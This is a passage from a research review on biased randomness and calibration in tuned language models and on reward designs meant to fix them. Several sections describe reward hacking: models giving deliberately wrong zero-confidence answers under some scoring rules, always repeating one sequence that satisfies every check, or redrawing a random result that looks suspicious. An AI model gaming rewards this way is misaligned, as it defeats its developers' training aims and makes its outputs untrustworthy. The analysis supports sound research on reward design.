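The timing evidence best fits the view that earlier training is the cause. OLMo-2's distance from the target had already grown before its preference stage, and Mistral's grew without one. But OLMo-2's distance grew by the same amount again during DPO, which earlier training alone does not explain. It also grew a little during reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which involved no raters. That increase fits the argument about scoring one answer at a time.

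The direction of the bias is harder to interpret. Models often pick 7 from the range 1 to 10, as people do, but they could have learned this equally well from raters or from text that people wrote. For 1 to 100, Jang and colleagues found that models from different developers had different favourites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 47 in all 200 requests, Llama 3.3 70B picked 53 in 89% of them, and DeepSeek's V3.2 most often picked 1. GPT-5.4 preferred 73, but picked it only 11% of the time. The models should agree more than this if raters everywhere shared one favourite number and training simply amplified it. The results fit better with tuning having enlarged small differences between the starting models.

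The tendency to avoid repeats seems to come from tuning rather than pretraining, since West and Potts found it in tuned models but not in the base models they were built from. It may still come from raters, from instruction data or from the model counting out a balanced list. Nobody has published alternation rates for one model after each training stage, so the evidence does not yet favour any of these explanations.

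Mistral's example is weaker evidence for bias without raters than it seems, because developers often take instruction data from models that have already had preference training. A model with no preference stage of its own can pick up raters' preferences from that data. Olmo 3's Instruct version, for instance, learned partly from answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Instructed to Bias* describes the instruction data of the Mistral model it tested as unknown.

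The evidence suggests that the base model has weak favourites, instruction tuning makes them strong, and preference training usually strengthens them further. A model can repeat one number even without raters' mistakes about chance. We can't tell from these studies whether those mistakes make the problem worse, because none varied the raters' judgements while holding everything else constant.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

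A suitable experiment would label one set of answer pairs twice. Lay raters would choose the answer they thought better, and a program would compute the correct choice. Researchers would then train two copies of the same model with identical settings, one on each set of labels.

Some pairs should be coin sequences of equal length, which the program would record as ties. Others should have a clear winner, such as answers of 2% and 95% for the chance that someone who tests positive has a rare disease. Without pairs that have a clear winner, the program's labels would contain almost nothing to learn, and the copy trained on them might stay accurate only because it had barely changed.

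The formula for the ideal tuned model gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose that raters' choices give a sequence $s$ extra points for each additional change between heads and tails. For a model that starts as a fair coin, training multiplies the odds of a change at every step by $e^{s/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the KL penalty weight, so the alternation rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s/\lambda}}$$

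To reach the 70% that Van Koevering and Kleinberg found in most tuned models, $s/\lambda$ must be 0.85. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it reaches that value if just 52% of raters prefer the sequence with one more change. The copy trained on the program's labels has an $s$ of zero and should stay at 50%. Detecting a 52% preference reliably takes about 4,400 comparisons between sequences one change apart, which is a small number for preference data.

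If only the copy trained on lay labels alternated too much, the raters would be the cause. If both copies moved away from their targets by the same amount, the cause would be the training method. If the model was already biased before training on either set of labels, and neither set changed the bias much, the cause would be earlier training. The cause could well be a mixture of these, and the difference between the two copies would measure how much the raters contributed.

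The starting model matters as much as the labels, so researchers should repeat the experiment from at least two instruction-tuned models, one trained on ordinary data and one trained on examples that used a random number generator to answer requests for random choices. Neither should be trained on answers written by preference-trained models, because raters' tastes would then influence both models before the experiment began. Researchers should also test requests that appeared in none of the pairs, such as picking a name or a number, because users' requests for random choices will rarely resemble the training examples.

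## Rewards computed by a program instead of a rater

A developer who doesn't trust raters on questions of chance can have code score the answers instead. For a probability problem, this programmatic reward compares each answer with the correct result. A program can calculate that someone who tests positive in the Harvard question has a 1 in 51 chance of being ill, so it would reward "2%" and not the more popular "95%". For a forecast, the program compares the answer with what later happened. For fairness between groups, it can compare error rates over thousands of decisions, but only after someone has chosen which rates should be equal.

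A program can't check whether a single coin flip was random, because a model that flips fairly will answer "heads" half the time, and a model that always answers "heads" gives the same output. Programmatic rewards therefore work much better for training models to state probabilities than for training them to make random choices.

### Why honest probabilities score best

The usual reward for a stated probability comes from the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so developers use the negative of the score as the reward. If an event has a 0.7 chance of happening and the model states the probability $q$, the average score is

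$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = 0.21 + (q-0.7)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q$ is 0.7. The average penalty is therefore 0.21 for an honest forecast and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Statisticians call a formula a proper scoring rule if honest reports get the best average score. Another is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily, with no upper limit.

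Some sensible-looking formulas are not proper. If the program penalized the plain gap between the stated probability and the outcome instead of the squared gap, an honest 0.7 would receive an average penalty of 0.42, while a claim of certainty would receive only 0.30. Training would then teach the model to overstate its confidence, as raters who like confident answers already do.

Scoring one answer at a time does no harm here, because the best reply to the request is always "70%", and the noise in the outcomes averages out over many questions.

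### Training models to state their confidence

The same scores can teach a model to say how likely its answers are to be right. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on trivia questions. The model first answered a question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the log score to reward only the rating. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and the share of correct answers in each group. Training reduced this gap from 0.35 to 0.02, and accuracy stayed at 63%.

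The skill carried over to medical exam questions, where the calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On common-sense questions the error stayed at about 0.29, although the model became better at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the answer and the confidence together. Their reward gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence $q$:

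$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - (1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If a model has a chance $p$ of being right and reports $p$ as its confidence, its average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right.

They tested this on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have to guess. With a reward for correctness alone, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. With the combined reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the error was 0.03. Prompting the first model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward. On six unfamiliar datasets,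 the error was 0.21 with the combined reward and 0.46 with the reward for correctness alone, a large improvement that still left the model's stated confidence far from its accuracy.

The point for correctness is essential. Under the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by answering "Unknown" and stating 0% confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided this by fixing the answers before training the confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed what happens without either safeguard. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on similar questions with missing paragraphs and got these accuracies:

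| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness and log score | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the Brier score changes the average reward for an honest model to $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. The model then earns more by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores zero. With the log score, the threshold is about 65%. A proper scoring rule can therefore still train a model to stop trying to answer correctly. This fits the table, where accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions.

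### Training on forecasts

For forecasts, the program compares the model's stated probability with what later happens. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a way to avoid the wait by using past events and giving the model only information from before a cutoff date. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used this method to train OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions from the news. One question was whether the March 2026 report would show US consumer prices up at least 4.0% from a year earlier.

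On 965 new questions, training improved the model's average Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165, whether the reward was the Brier score or the log score. For comparison, always forecasting 28.5%, the share of these questions whose answer was yes, would score 0.204. The calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.057 with the Brier score and to 0.043 with the log score. A third proper rule, which puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%, reduced it only to 0.095. All three rules give the best average score to the same honest forecast, but they differ in how strongly they correct each kind of error during training. Most of the comparison uses one training run per rule, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

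The model can also learn to gather its own evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to search the web before forecasting, using a Brier reward and more than 2,100 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. On 265 questions, it effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.5 (0.254 against 0.256) at about 5% of the cost.

Training on live events takes longer. *FutureWorld* (2026) presents a system that stores each prediction, waits for the outcome and then updates the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) notes that such rewards are sparse and delayed. Developers can use market prices as rewards instead, which Xu et al. describe as a trade-off between variance and bias. A price is available immediately and is less noisy than a single yes-or-no outcome, but a model trained on prices would also learn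 any mistakes that traders share.

The training algorithm can remove the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. Take the earlier rain forecasts of 70% and 95%, and suppose that a group contains equal numbers of each. If it rains, the 95% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.09. If it doesn't, the 70% forecast is better by 0.41. The honest forecast of 70% does better on average because its advantage when it stays dry is large enough to make up for dry days being less common. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the two gaps equal. Training then favours the 95% forecast, because it scores better seven times in ten.

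Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect with the log score. In a simulation, GRPO drove every forecast to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available. The calibration error was 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 without the division. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, but accuracy was almost the same, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Turtel and colleagues left out both the division and the KL penalty so that only the scoring rule would shape the forecasts.

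### The ten-heads trap

Random sequences look easier to score than single flips because a program can count the heads. Suppose a developer asks for 20 flips and rewards the model for getting close to ten heads. The reward is highest at exactly ten, so a model that maximises it will produce ten heads every time. A fair coin does so in only

$$\binom{20}{10} \Big/ 2^{20} = \frac{184{,}756}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 17.6\%$$

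of sequences. On average, it misses ten by about 1.8, and the program would penalise it for this. The developer has confused the long-run average with a rule for every short sequence, which is the error that Tversky and Kahneman called the law of small numbers.

The reward also makes the flips more predictable. If the first 19 flips contain ten heads, the last must be tails. Even if the model chose at random among all sequences with ten heads, neighbouring flips would differ 52.6% of the time (10/19). A reward for balance therefore produces some of the excess alternation that people show.

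Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. A developer might also reward an alternation rate close to 0.5, but a longer version of Falk and Konold's repeating pattern satisfies both rules:

HHTTHHTTHHTTHHTTHHTT

The sequence has ten heads in 20 flips and switches between heads and tails at nine of its 19 steps, which is as close to half as possible. A model could give this same sequence to every user and receive the maximum reward.

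A looser rule is less harmful. If the program accepts anything from 6 to 14 heads in 20 flips, about 96% of fair sequences pass, and the reward doesn't push the model towards exactly ten. But a model that gives the same acceptable sequence every time also passes, unless the program scores many replies together, as the section on training towards a stated distribution explains.

### Statistical tests as rewards

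Engineers who build random number generators have much better tests than counting heads. The best-known set, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has 15 tests that look for different departures from randomness in a string of ones and zeros. Each test gives a p-value, the chance that a truly random source would produce a result at least as unusual.

Rewarding high p-values would again teach a model to produce exactly ten heads every time. In a test that counts heads in 20 flips, the p-value reaches its maximum of 1 at exactly ten, but a random source produces high and low p-values equally often. *Quantum Random Numbers generated by the Cloud Superconducting Quantum Computer* (2019) describes a final step in the NIST procedure that checks for this even spread over many samples. A model that always produced ten heads would fail that step because all its p-values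 would be 1.

A developer could reward the model for passing the whole procedure, including that step. This would rule out crude patterns, but some of the tests need at least a million flips to give meaningful results, far more than a user would normally ask for. Passing also wouldn't show that the model's choices were unpredictable. The binary digits of π pass tests like these, yet anyone who recognises them can predict the rest.

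Specialists make the same point about random number generators. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) says the NIST tests measure how bad a generator is, not how good. Wang (2014), in *On the Design of LIL Tests for (Pseudo) Random Generators*, reports that it is easy to construct generators that the tests rate as good even though their output is easy to tell from random. *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* argues that even the weakest generators pass and that the tests give false confidence in insecure systems. NIST warns that no set of tests can certify a generator for a particular use, and in 2022 it decided to revise SP 800-22, the document that describes the tests.

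These criticisms concern cryptography, where an opponent is trying to guess the next number. A simulation or a scene in a novel may need only numbers with the right statistical properties, so the tests are more informative there. An audit or a lottery depends more on how the model made its choice, which can't be determined from the finished sequence.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for long lists of random digits, each in a single reply. Some of the lists would pass a simple frequency test because the digits appeared about equally often, but they repeated the same pattern every ten places.

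### Getting random numbers from outside the model

Computers already produce good random numbers, so the simplest remedy is to let the model use them. Gu and colleagues show why this can matter. They asked three Gemini models to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who learns the patrol's habits will target the server it inspects least. This attack would succeed 75% of the time against a fair random patrol, but between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time against the Gemini models.

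When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code, the models sensibly called Python's random number function, but the results were still not random. Such functions are pseudo-random, meaning that they calculate a sequence from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Each request ran in a fresh copy of Python, which apparently started from the same seed every time. Telling the model to use the current time as the seed fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models didn't always follow the instruction. Requests made at almost the same moment could also get similar results. (A clock is a poor seed for an audit or a lottery in any case, because someone who knows roughly when the draw took place can try the possible seeds.)

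Another option is to put a fresh random number in the request and have the model convert it into a choice. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, for example, a model can divide the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and pick the fifth colour. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters did this well enough to pass a statistical test when choosing among ten equally likely digits. Drawing from a bell curve required at least 8 billion parameters. Models therefore have trouble mainly with producing random numbers, rather than with using them. GPT-4o failed at the 70/30 choice for the same reason, since it applied the rule correctly but the numbers it made up were not random enough.

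*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) describes a method that needs no outside number. The model writes a random-looking string of characters, then calculates its answer from the string. For a coin flip, it might write "k7Qz", add up the characters' standard numerical codes (107, 55, 81 and 122) to get 365, and output "tails" because the total is odd.

This works because the software that runs a model already makes a random draw for each piece of text. A direct answer depends on one draw, which may be heavily biased, but a long string combines many. Suppose each character independently has a 70% chance of an odd code. The chance that the sum of $n$ codes is odd differs from one half by

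$$\frac{0.4^n}{2}$$

This is 20 percentage points for one character, about half a point for five and 0.005 points for ten. Real characters are not independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for correlated ones, as long as no character is too predictable and the model uses a suitable formula.

They tested the method on five models. One task was a weighted coin that should land tails 70% of the time. The table gives the distance between the target and the models' answers, measured as the Jensen–Shannon divergence multiplied by 1,000, where 0 is a perfect match. A real random number generator scored 2.

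| Model | Ordinary request | Using a string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111 | 4 |
| QwQ-32B | 110 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 86 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 2 |

GPT-4o's first score is what a model gets by always saying "tails". With the strings, two of the models did about as well as the generator. A model using the method also roughly broke even at rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns, with an average score near zero.

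Gu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because their models favoured certain seeds when asked to make one up. The results may differ because a model can more easily favour particular short numbers than particular long strings. Misaki and Akiba did see failures when a model used only the first character of its string, which throws away most of the randomness. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters also often got the calculation wrong.

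### When borrowed randomness is enough

For an explicit request, such as to flip a coin, draw a raffle winner or assign patients to treatment, a properly seeded generator is the best answer. It makes the raters' ideas about randomness irrelevant to the draw, and it needs no new theory of training. The model could still spoil the result by drawing again when the first sequence has a suspiciously long run. A developer can guard against this with a programmatic reward that checks the records to see whether the model called the generator once and reported what came back. The code has to check the records because it can't tell whether "heads" was random.

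Rewarding a model for using a random number generator is harder when the request doesn't mention chance. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to write a multiple-choice question and give the correct answer, and the models usually put that answer at C. A teacher who asks for a quiz is unlikely to add that the position of the right answer should be random, and a model that doesn't detect the need for randomness won't call a generator. The same problem arises when a model plans a patrol from instructions that mention only security, or always lists the same supplier first when several are equally good. The reward could cover such cases, but someone would first have to recognise them and add them to the training data.

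A generator also can't supply the probabilities. If a user asks for a story about a nurse, a random number could help choose the character's age and background, but the model still has to determine which ages and backgrounds are plausible and how common each should be. Strings help somewhat with open-ended requests. When Misaki and Akiba gave DeepSeek-R1 real users' requests eight times each, it produced an average of 3.4 distinct answers with an ordinary instruction to be diverse and 5.3 with a string. But more variety doesn't ensure the right proportions, and calling a tool for every small choice in a story would be slow, so the model's own probabilities need to be right for these choices.

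## Training towards a stated distribution

A developer can correct the model's own probabilities by writing down a target distribution, collecting many of the model's answers to the same request, and rewarding the model for frequencies close to the target. Raters don't score the answers, so their mistaken ideas about chance do no harm unless those ideas shaped the target.

### Why a shared score gives no signal

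Suppose a model flips a coin once in each of eight separate replies and says "heads" in seven. The share of heads is 0.875 instead of 0.5, so the total variation distance from the target is 0.375. The obvious reward gives all eight answers a score of −0.375, because only the whole group can be right or wrong. GRPO then subtracts the group's average score, also −0.375, so every answer ends up with zero and the model learns nothing. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) proves this and confirms it in a ten-step trial run, in which the training signal was zero at every step.

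They then tried to fix this by splitting 256 answers into four groups of 64, scoring each group, and subtracting the average of the four scores, so that groups closer to the target got a higher reward. On most of the training targets, the typical distance from the target was 0.55 both before and after training. One weakness of this reward is that every answer in a group still gets the same credit, whether or not it brought the group closer to the target.

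The reward can also favour the wrong model, in a milder form of the ten-heads trap. If a coin should land heads 1% of the time, a group of 64 flips from a correct model usually contains no heads or one, and its share of heads misses the target by 1.05 percentage points on average. A model that never says "heads" always misses by 1 point, so it scores slightly better on average.

### The witness advantage

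The solution that Arabi and colleagues propose is to give each answer its own score, based on how common that answer is in the group. They start from the squared distance between the model's probabilities $\pi(x)$ and the target probabilities $q(x)$:

$$D = \sum_x (\pi(x) - q(x))^2$$

If the model becomes slightly more likely to give the answer $x$, this distance changes at the rate $2(\pi(x) - q(x))$. To reduce the distance, training should therefore reward $x$ in proportion to $q(x) - \pi(x)$, which is positive for answers the model gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often.

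Training has only a sample of answers, so it needs an estimate of $\pi(x)$. The share of the whole group that gave the same answer would be biased, because each answer always matches itself. The researchers therefore count only the other answers. If $\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the others that match answer $x_i$, the score is

$$A_i = 2\,\big(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

They call this the witness advantage, after the witness function, a statistical tool for locating where two distributions differ. The other answers are independent draws from the same model, so on average the share of them that are $x$ equals $\pi(x)$, and the average update reduces $D$ as directly as possible.

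In the group with seven heads, each "heads" has six matches among the other seven answers, and the "tails" has none:

| | Share among the other seven | Witness advantage | After subtracting the group average of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven "heads" | 6/7 | 2(0.5 − 0.857) = −0.71 | −0.21 |
| The one "tails" | 0 | 2(0.5 − 0) = +1.0 | +1.5 |

Training now makes "tails" more likely and "heads" less likely. If the group had contained four of each, all eight answers would have scored the same, so subtracting the average would have reduced every score to zero and left the model unchanged.

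When the researchers kept only the sign of the score and ignored its size, training worked about as well on most kinds of target but failed on those with many rare outcomes. Suppose an outcome should appear once in 1,000 answers. Among 63 other answers, it looks too rare whenever it is absent and too common whenever it is present, and the sign would be the same if it should appear once in 500.

### The group average still causes trouble

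Subtracting the group's average normally just reduces noise, but here it also changes what the model learns. Each extra "heads" lowers the scores of the other "heads" answers, so the average depends on the answer it is supposed to be a neutral yardstick for. Arabi and colleagues work out where training leads as a result. For a coin that should land heads with probability $q$, and groups of $G$ answers, the model settles at

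$$q + \frac{q - 0.5}{G - 2}$$

A fair coin stays fair with groups of three or more. A 70% coin ends up at 80% with groups of four, 73% with groups of eight and 70.3% with groups of 64, the size used in the paper.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem affects any reward that depends on the rest of the group. It calls this a tournament because an answer gains by lowering the scores of the others. The worst case is a group of two. If the two answers match, both get the same penalty, which cancels out when GRPO compares them. The comparison then depends only on which answer has the higher target probability, so the model learns to give the most popular answer every time.

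They tested this on survey questions. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the target was how people in that country had really answered. The plain reward in the table is like the witness advantage, but with half the penalty for matching other answers. Team-GRPO is the researchers' own fix, which credits each answer with the change it makes to the whole group's average reward. The figures are squared distances from the target on new questions, and the untrained model scored 0.197:

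| | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward with GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Witness advantage with GRPO | 0.491 | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

GRPO with groups of two left the model much worse than it was before training. With groups of eight, the witness advantage did as well as the fix.

### How well it works

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model by current standards, for about an hour on one graphics processor. Each request described a distribution and asked for one draw from it. The 80 target distributions used in training came from five families, including biased coins and binomial counts.

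The untrained model usually named the distribution correctly but sampled from it badly. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 68%. Training reduced this to 4%, which is still eight times the correct probability.

The main test used 100 targets from five families that were not in the training set. The table gives the typical excess distance, which is the total variation distance minus the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance. It also gives scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions.

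| | Excess distance | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58% | 51% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58% | 51% |
| Supervised training on the target | 0.406 | 48% | 28% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58% | 53% |

The witness advantage removed about a third of the error on unfamiliar distributions, so the model still sampled them poorly. It did much better on familiar ones, where the excess distance fell from 0.477 to 0.101 (excluding one difficult family). Supervised training did better still on both the training targets and new settings of the same families, but it lowered scores by 10 points on MMLU and 23 on IFEval.

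In a second experiment, closer to ordinary use, the researchers trained the model on draws from urns of coloured balls and on survey answers from different countries, with the probabilities stated in the request. Training removed 80% to 92% of the excess distance on new requests of both kinds, and 61% to 72% on an unfamiliar task about the book preferences of demographic groups. When the request left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country, training still removed 56% to 69%. This last result matters most for everyday use, because few users state a distribution. The model's MMLU score fell by about 2 points this time.

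### Supervised training on the target

Supervised training is older and simpler. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, used the loss

$$-\sum_x q(x) \ln \pi(x)$$

which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the target's. This is the ordinary loss of instruction tuning, applied to every acceptable answer instead of one. Before training, Gemma and Llama 2 each gave 5 in over 60% of requests for a number from 1 to 10. Afterwards, they gave all ten numbers about equally often. Training on five kinds of request, such as fruits, dates and first names, also made answers to a sixth kind more varied.

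*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 12 models with up to 27 billion parameters. One of its two methods trains the model to match the right probability for every possible next piece of text. Suppose a model writes digit by digit and must choose a whole number from 1 to 20, each equally likely. Eleven of the 20 numbers start with 1, so the first digit should be 1 with probability 11/20. After a 1, the model should stop with probability 1/11 and add each of the ten digits with probability 1/11. The other method trains on many random draws from the target distribution. It needed about ten times as many updates but worked about as well.

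The typical error fell by a factor of two to four on families of distributions held out of training. Training on numbers also changed how models answered requests such as "think of a city". Gemma 3 27B answered each of 102 such requests 100 times, and the share of distinct answers rose from 6% before training to 40% after. Eight of the 12 models gave more varied answers after training, while the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models gave less varied ones.

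The effect on other abilities also varied. Most models, especially the smaller ones, scored lower on general tests after training, most clearly in school arithmetic. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on bare, short answers discourages models from writing out their reasoning. But scores on a short version of MMLU rose slightly on average, so supervised training doesn't inevitably cause the ten-point drop seen in the smaller study. Developers could probably reduce the damage by mixing ordinary requests into the training data, but neither study tested this.

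Supervised training can use samples from the target distribution instead of written probabilities. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected over 90 tasks with varied answers, including survey responses, poems and random draws. They showed a base model a description of each task, followed by many answers in random order, and trained it to predict each answer. On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, the tuned model predicted the answers better than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons. This is notable because most methods for tuned models try only to restore the base model's variety.

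### Matching a target while solving problems

In these experiments every answer was equally acceptable. A developer may instead want a mixture of answers that must also be correct, such as solutions in several languages. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, combined a reward for correctness with one for matching a target distribution.

They compared four measures of distance from the target, each of which gives a different reward. In the table, $q$ is the target share of an answer's category and $\hat{p}$ is that category's share of the group, including the answer itself. The last two columns apply each formula to the group with seven heads.

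| Measure of distance | Reward | "Heads" | "Tails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $q - \hat{p}$ | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| Forward KL | $q/\hat{p} - 1$ | −0.43 | +3.00 |
| Reverse KL | $\ln(q/\hat{p})$ | −0.56 | +1.39 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{q+\hat{p}}{2\hat{p}}$ | −0.12 | +0.46 |

For a plain coin flip, the choice makes no difference under standard GRPO. A group of flips contains only two different scores, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the size of the gap between them. The choice matters when there are three or more categories, or a second reward for correctness. Forward KL then gives an especially strong push to rare categories.

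The squared-error row covers an earlier method, GAPO (2025), which rewards answers that are rare in their group and so aims for equal shares. Kulkarni and colleagues extend it to unequal targets. GAPO counts each answer as a match for itself, and Arabi and colleagues calculate that this nearly doubles the pull towards a few favourite answers.

The Meta researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with solutions in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French, and on programming problems, with solutions in Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript. One target gave all five languages equal shares. The other excluded English and Chinese for mathematics, and Python and C++ for programming, and gave the remaining three languages a third each. The requests didn't mention a language, so the mixture had to come from training.

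When rewarded only for correctness, the model drifted from a nearly even mixture towards Chinese on one set of mathematics problems, Spanish on another and Python on the programming problems. This is good evidence for the argument about scoring one answer at a time, since no rater was involved and the reward didn't directly favour any language. With the added reward, the model came close to the equal mixture on all three sets. The unequal target was harder to match, and each time reverse KL came closest and squared error did worst.

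Typical accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with the reward for correctness alone. On school mathematics, for example, it was 80% to 84% instead of 87%. Part of the loss may come from making the model use its weaker languages, but the experiment can't separate this from other causes. Simulating a fair coin doesn't involve this trade-off, because "heads" and "tails" are equally correct.

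### When an answer never appears

All these group rewards depend on the model giving each answer at least occasionally. If a model answers "heads" 99% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no tails. Every answer in such a group gets the same score, so the group provides no training signal, as happened with the shared score. In some of Kulkarni and colleagues' runs, a language that should have made up a fifth or a third of the answers fell below 2%.

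A group reward is harder to use on a strongly tuned model. In the 70/30 choice described earlier, GPT-4o favoured A by 2.5 million to 1, so its samples would almost never include the other answer for the reward to reinforce. Supervised training doesn't have this problem, because the developer supplies the missing answers. The Meta researchers used a short round of supervised training first, so that all five languages would appear in the model's output. Following that with a group reward seems the most sensible approach for a model that has already settled on one answer.

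Long answers cause the opposite difficulty. There are over a million possible sequences of 20 coin flips, so a group of 64 fair sequences will almost never include a match, and a method that compares whole sequences would get almost no information from it. The developer could instead compare a summary, such as the number of heads, with its true distribution. This would avoid training the model to give exactly ten heads every time, but the developer would need similar targets for alternation and long runs. For free text, Arabi and colleagues suggest counting similar answers as partial matches, but they have not yet tried this.

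### Asking for the probabilities instead

Verbalized sampling is meant to produce the right frequencies without training. The user asks for several possible answers in one reply, each with a probability, and software then draws one. The paper that introduced the method, which also measured typicality bias, reported that it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. GPT-4o can state simple distributions almost perfectly but fails to sample from them, which is another reason to expect the method to work.

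However, verbalized sampling works only if the model's stated probabilities are correct. The small Qwen model wrote lists that were typically 0.71 away from the target, so verbalized sampling reduced its excess distance only from 0.589 to 0.518. The benefit may also come mostly from asking for many answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions to compare the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the original prompt covered 78% of the possibilities and the plain request covered 93%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 89% and 92%.

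For a coin or a die, verbalized sampling is of little use, since the user already knows the probabilities and could give them to a random number generator. It is more useful when the user doesn't know the options, as with plots for a story, and the probabilities then depend on the model's judgement.

### Who sets the target

Every method in this section needs a target distribution, but only some requests imply one. A fair coin should land heads half the time, but it is unclear how often each name should come up when a user asks for a random first name. Zhang and colleagues (2024) considered making all names equally likely but used the names of American babies born in 2022 as their benchmark. A novelist writing about pensioners in Nairobi would need different names.

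A developer who doesn't choose a target distribution still trains towards one. Huang and colleagues identify the target in ordinary reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards as the model's current mixture of rewarded answers. Nobody has chosen that mixture or has any reason to think it is fair.

A developer who trains a model to match a distribution of opinions has to choose whose opinions to match. A model matched to the adults of one country would give different answers from one matched to the users of a product or to the whole world. Gao and colleagues warn that developers should choose the population with care, because the model will reproduce that population's disagreements. Matching a population is reasonable for simulating a survey, but it is a poor way to answer a user who wants to know whether a vaccine is safe.

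Creative work has no natural proportions. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a reward for quality and another based on how often a story's genre, style and tone appear in its group. If rarer types score higher, training favours equal shares of every genre on the developer's list, except where quality differs. Equal shares may be a good target, but they are the developer's choice and depend on how the developer divided up the genres.

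If a model sets the target distribution, the result depends on which model is used. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked nine open-weight models to write out how likely travellers were to choose each of 300 airports, and ran similar tests for restaurants and products. Each model's top choices soon stabilised over repeated requests, but answers varied widely between models. Even switching between Llama models of different sizes changed the answers more than changing the traveller or the setting within one model. Stable answers from one model therefore don't show that the distribution is right.

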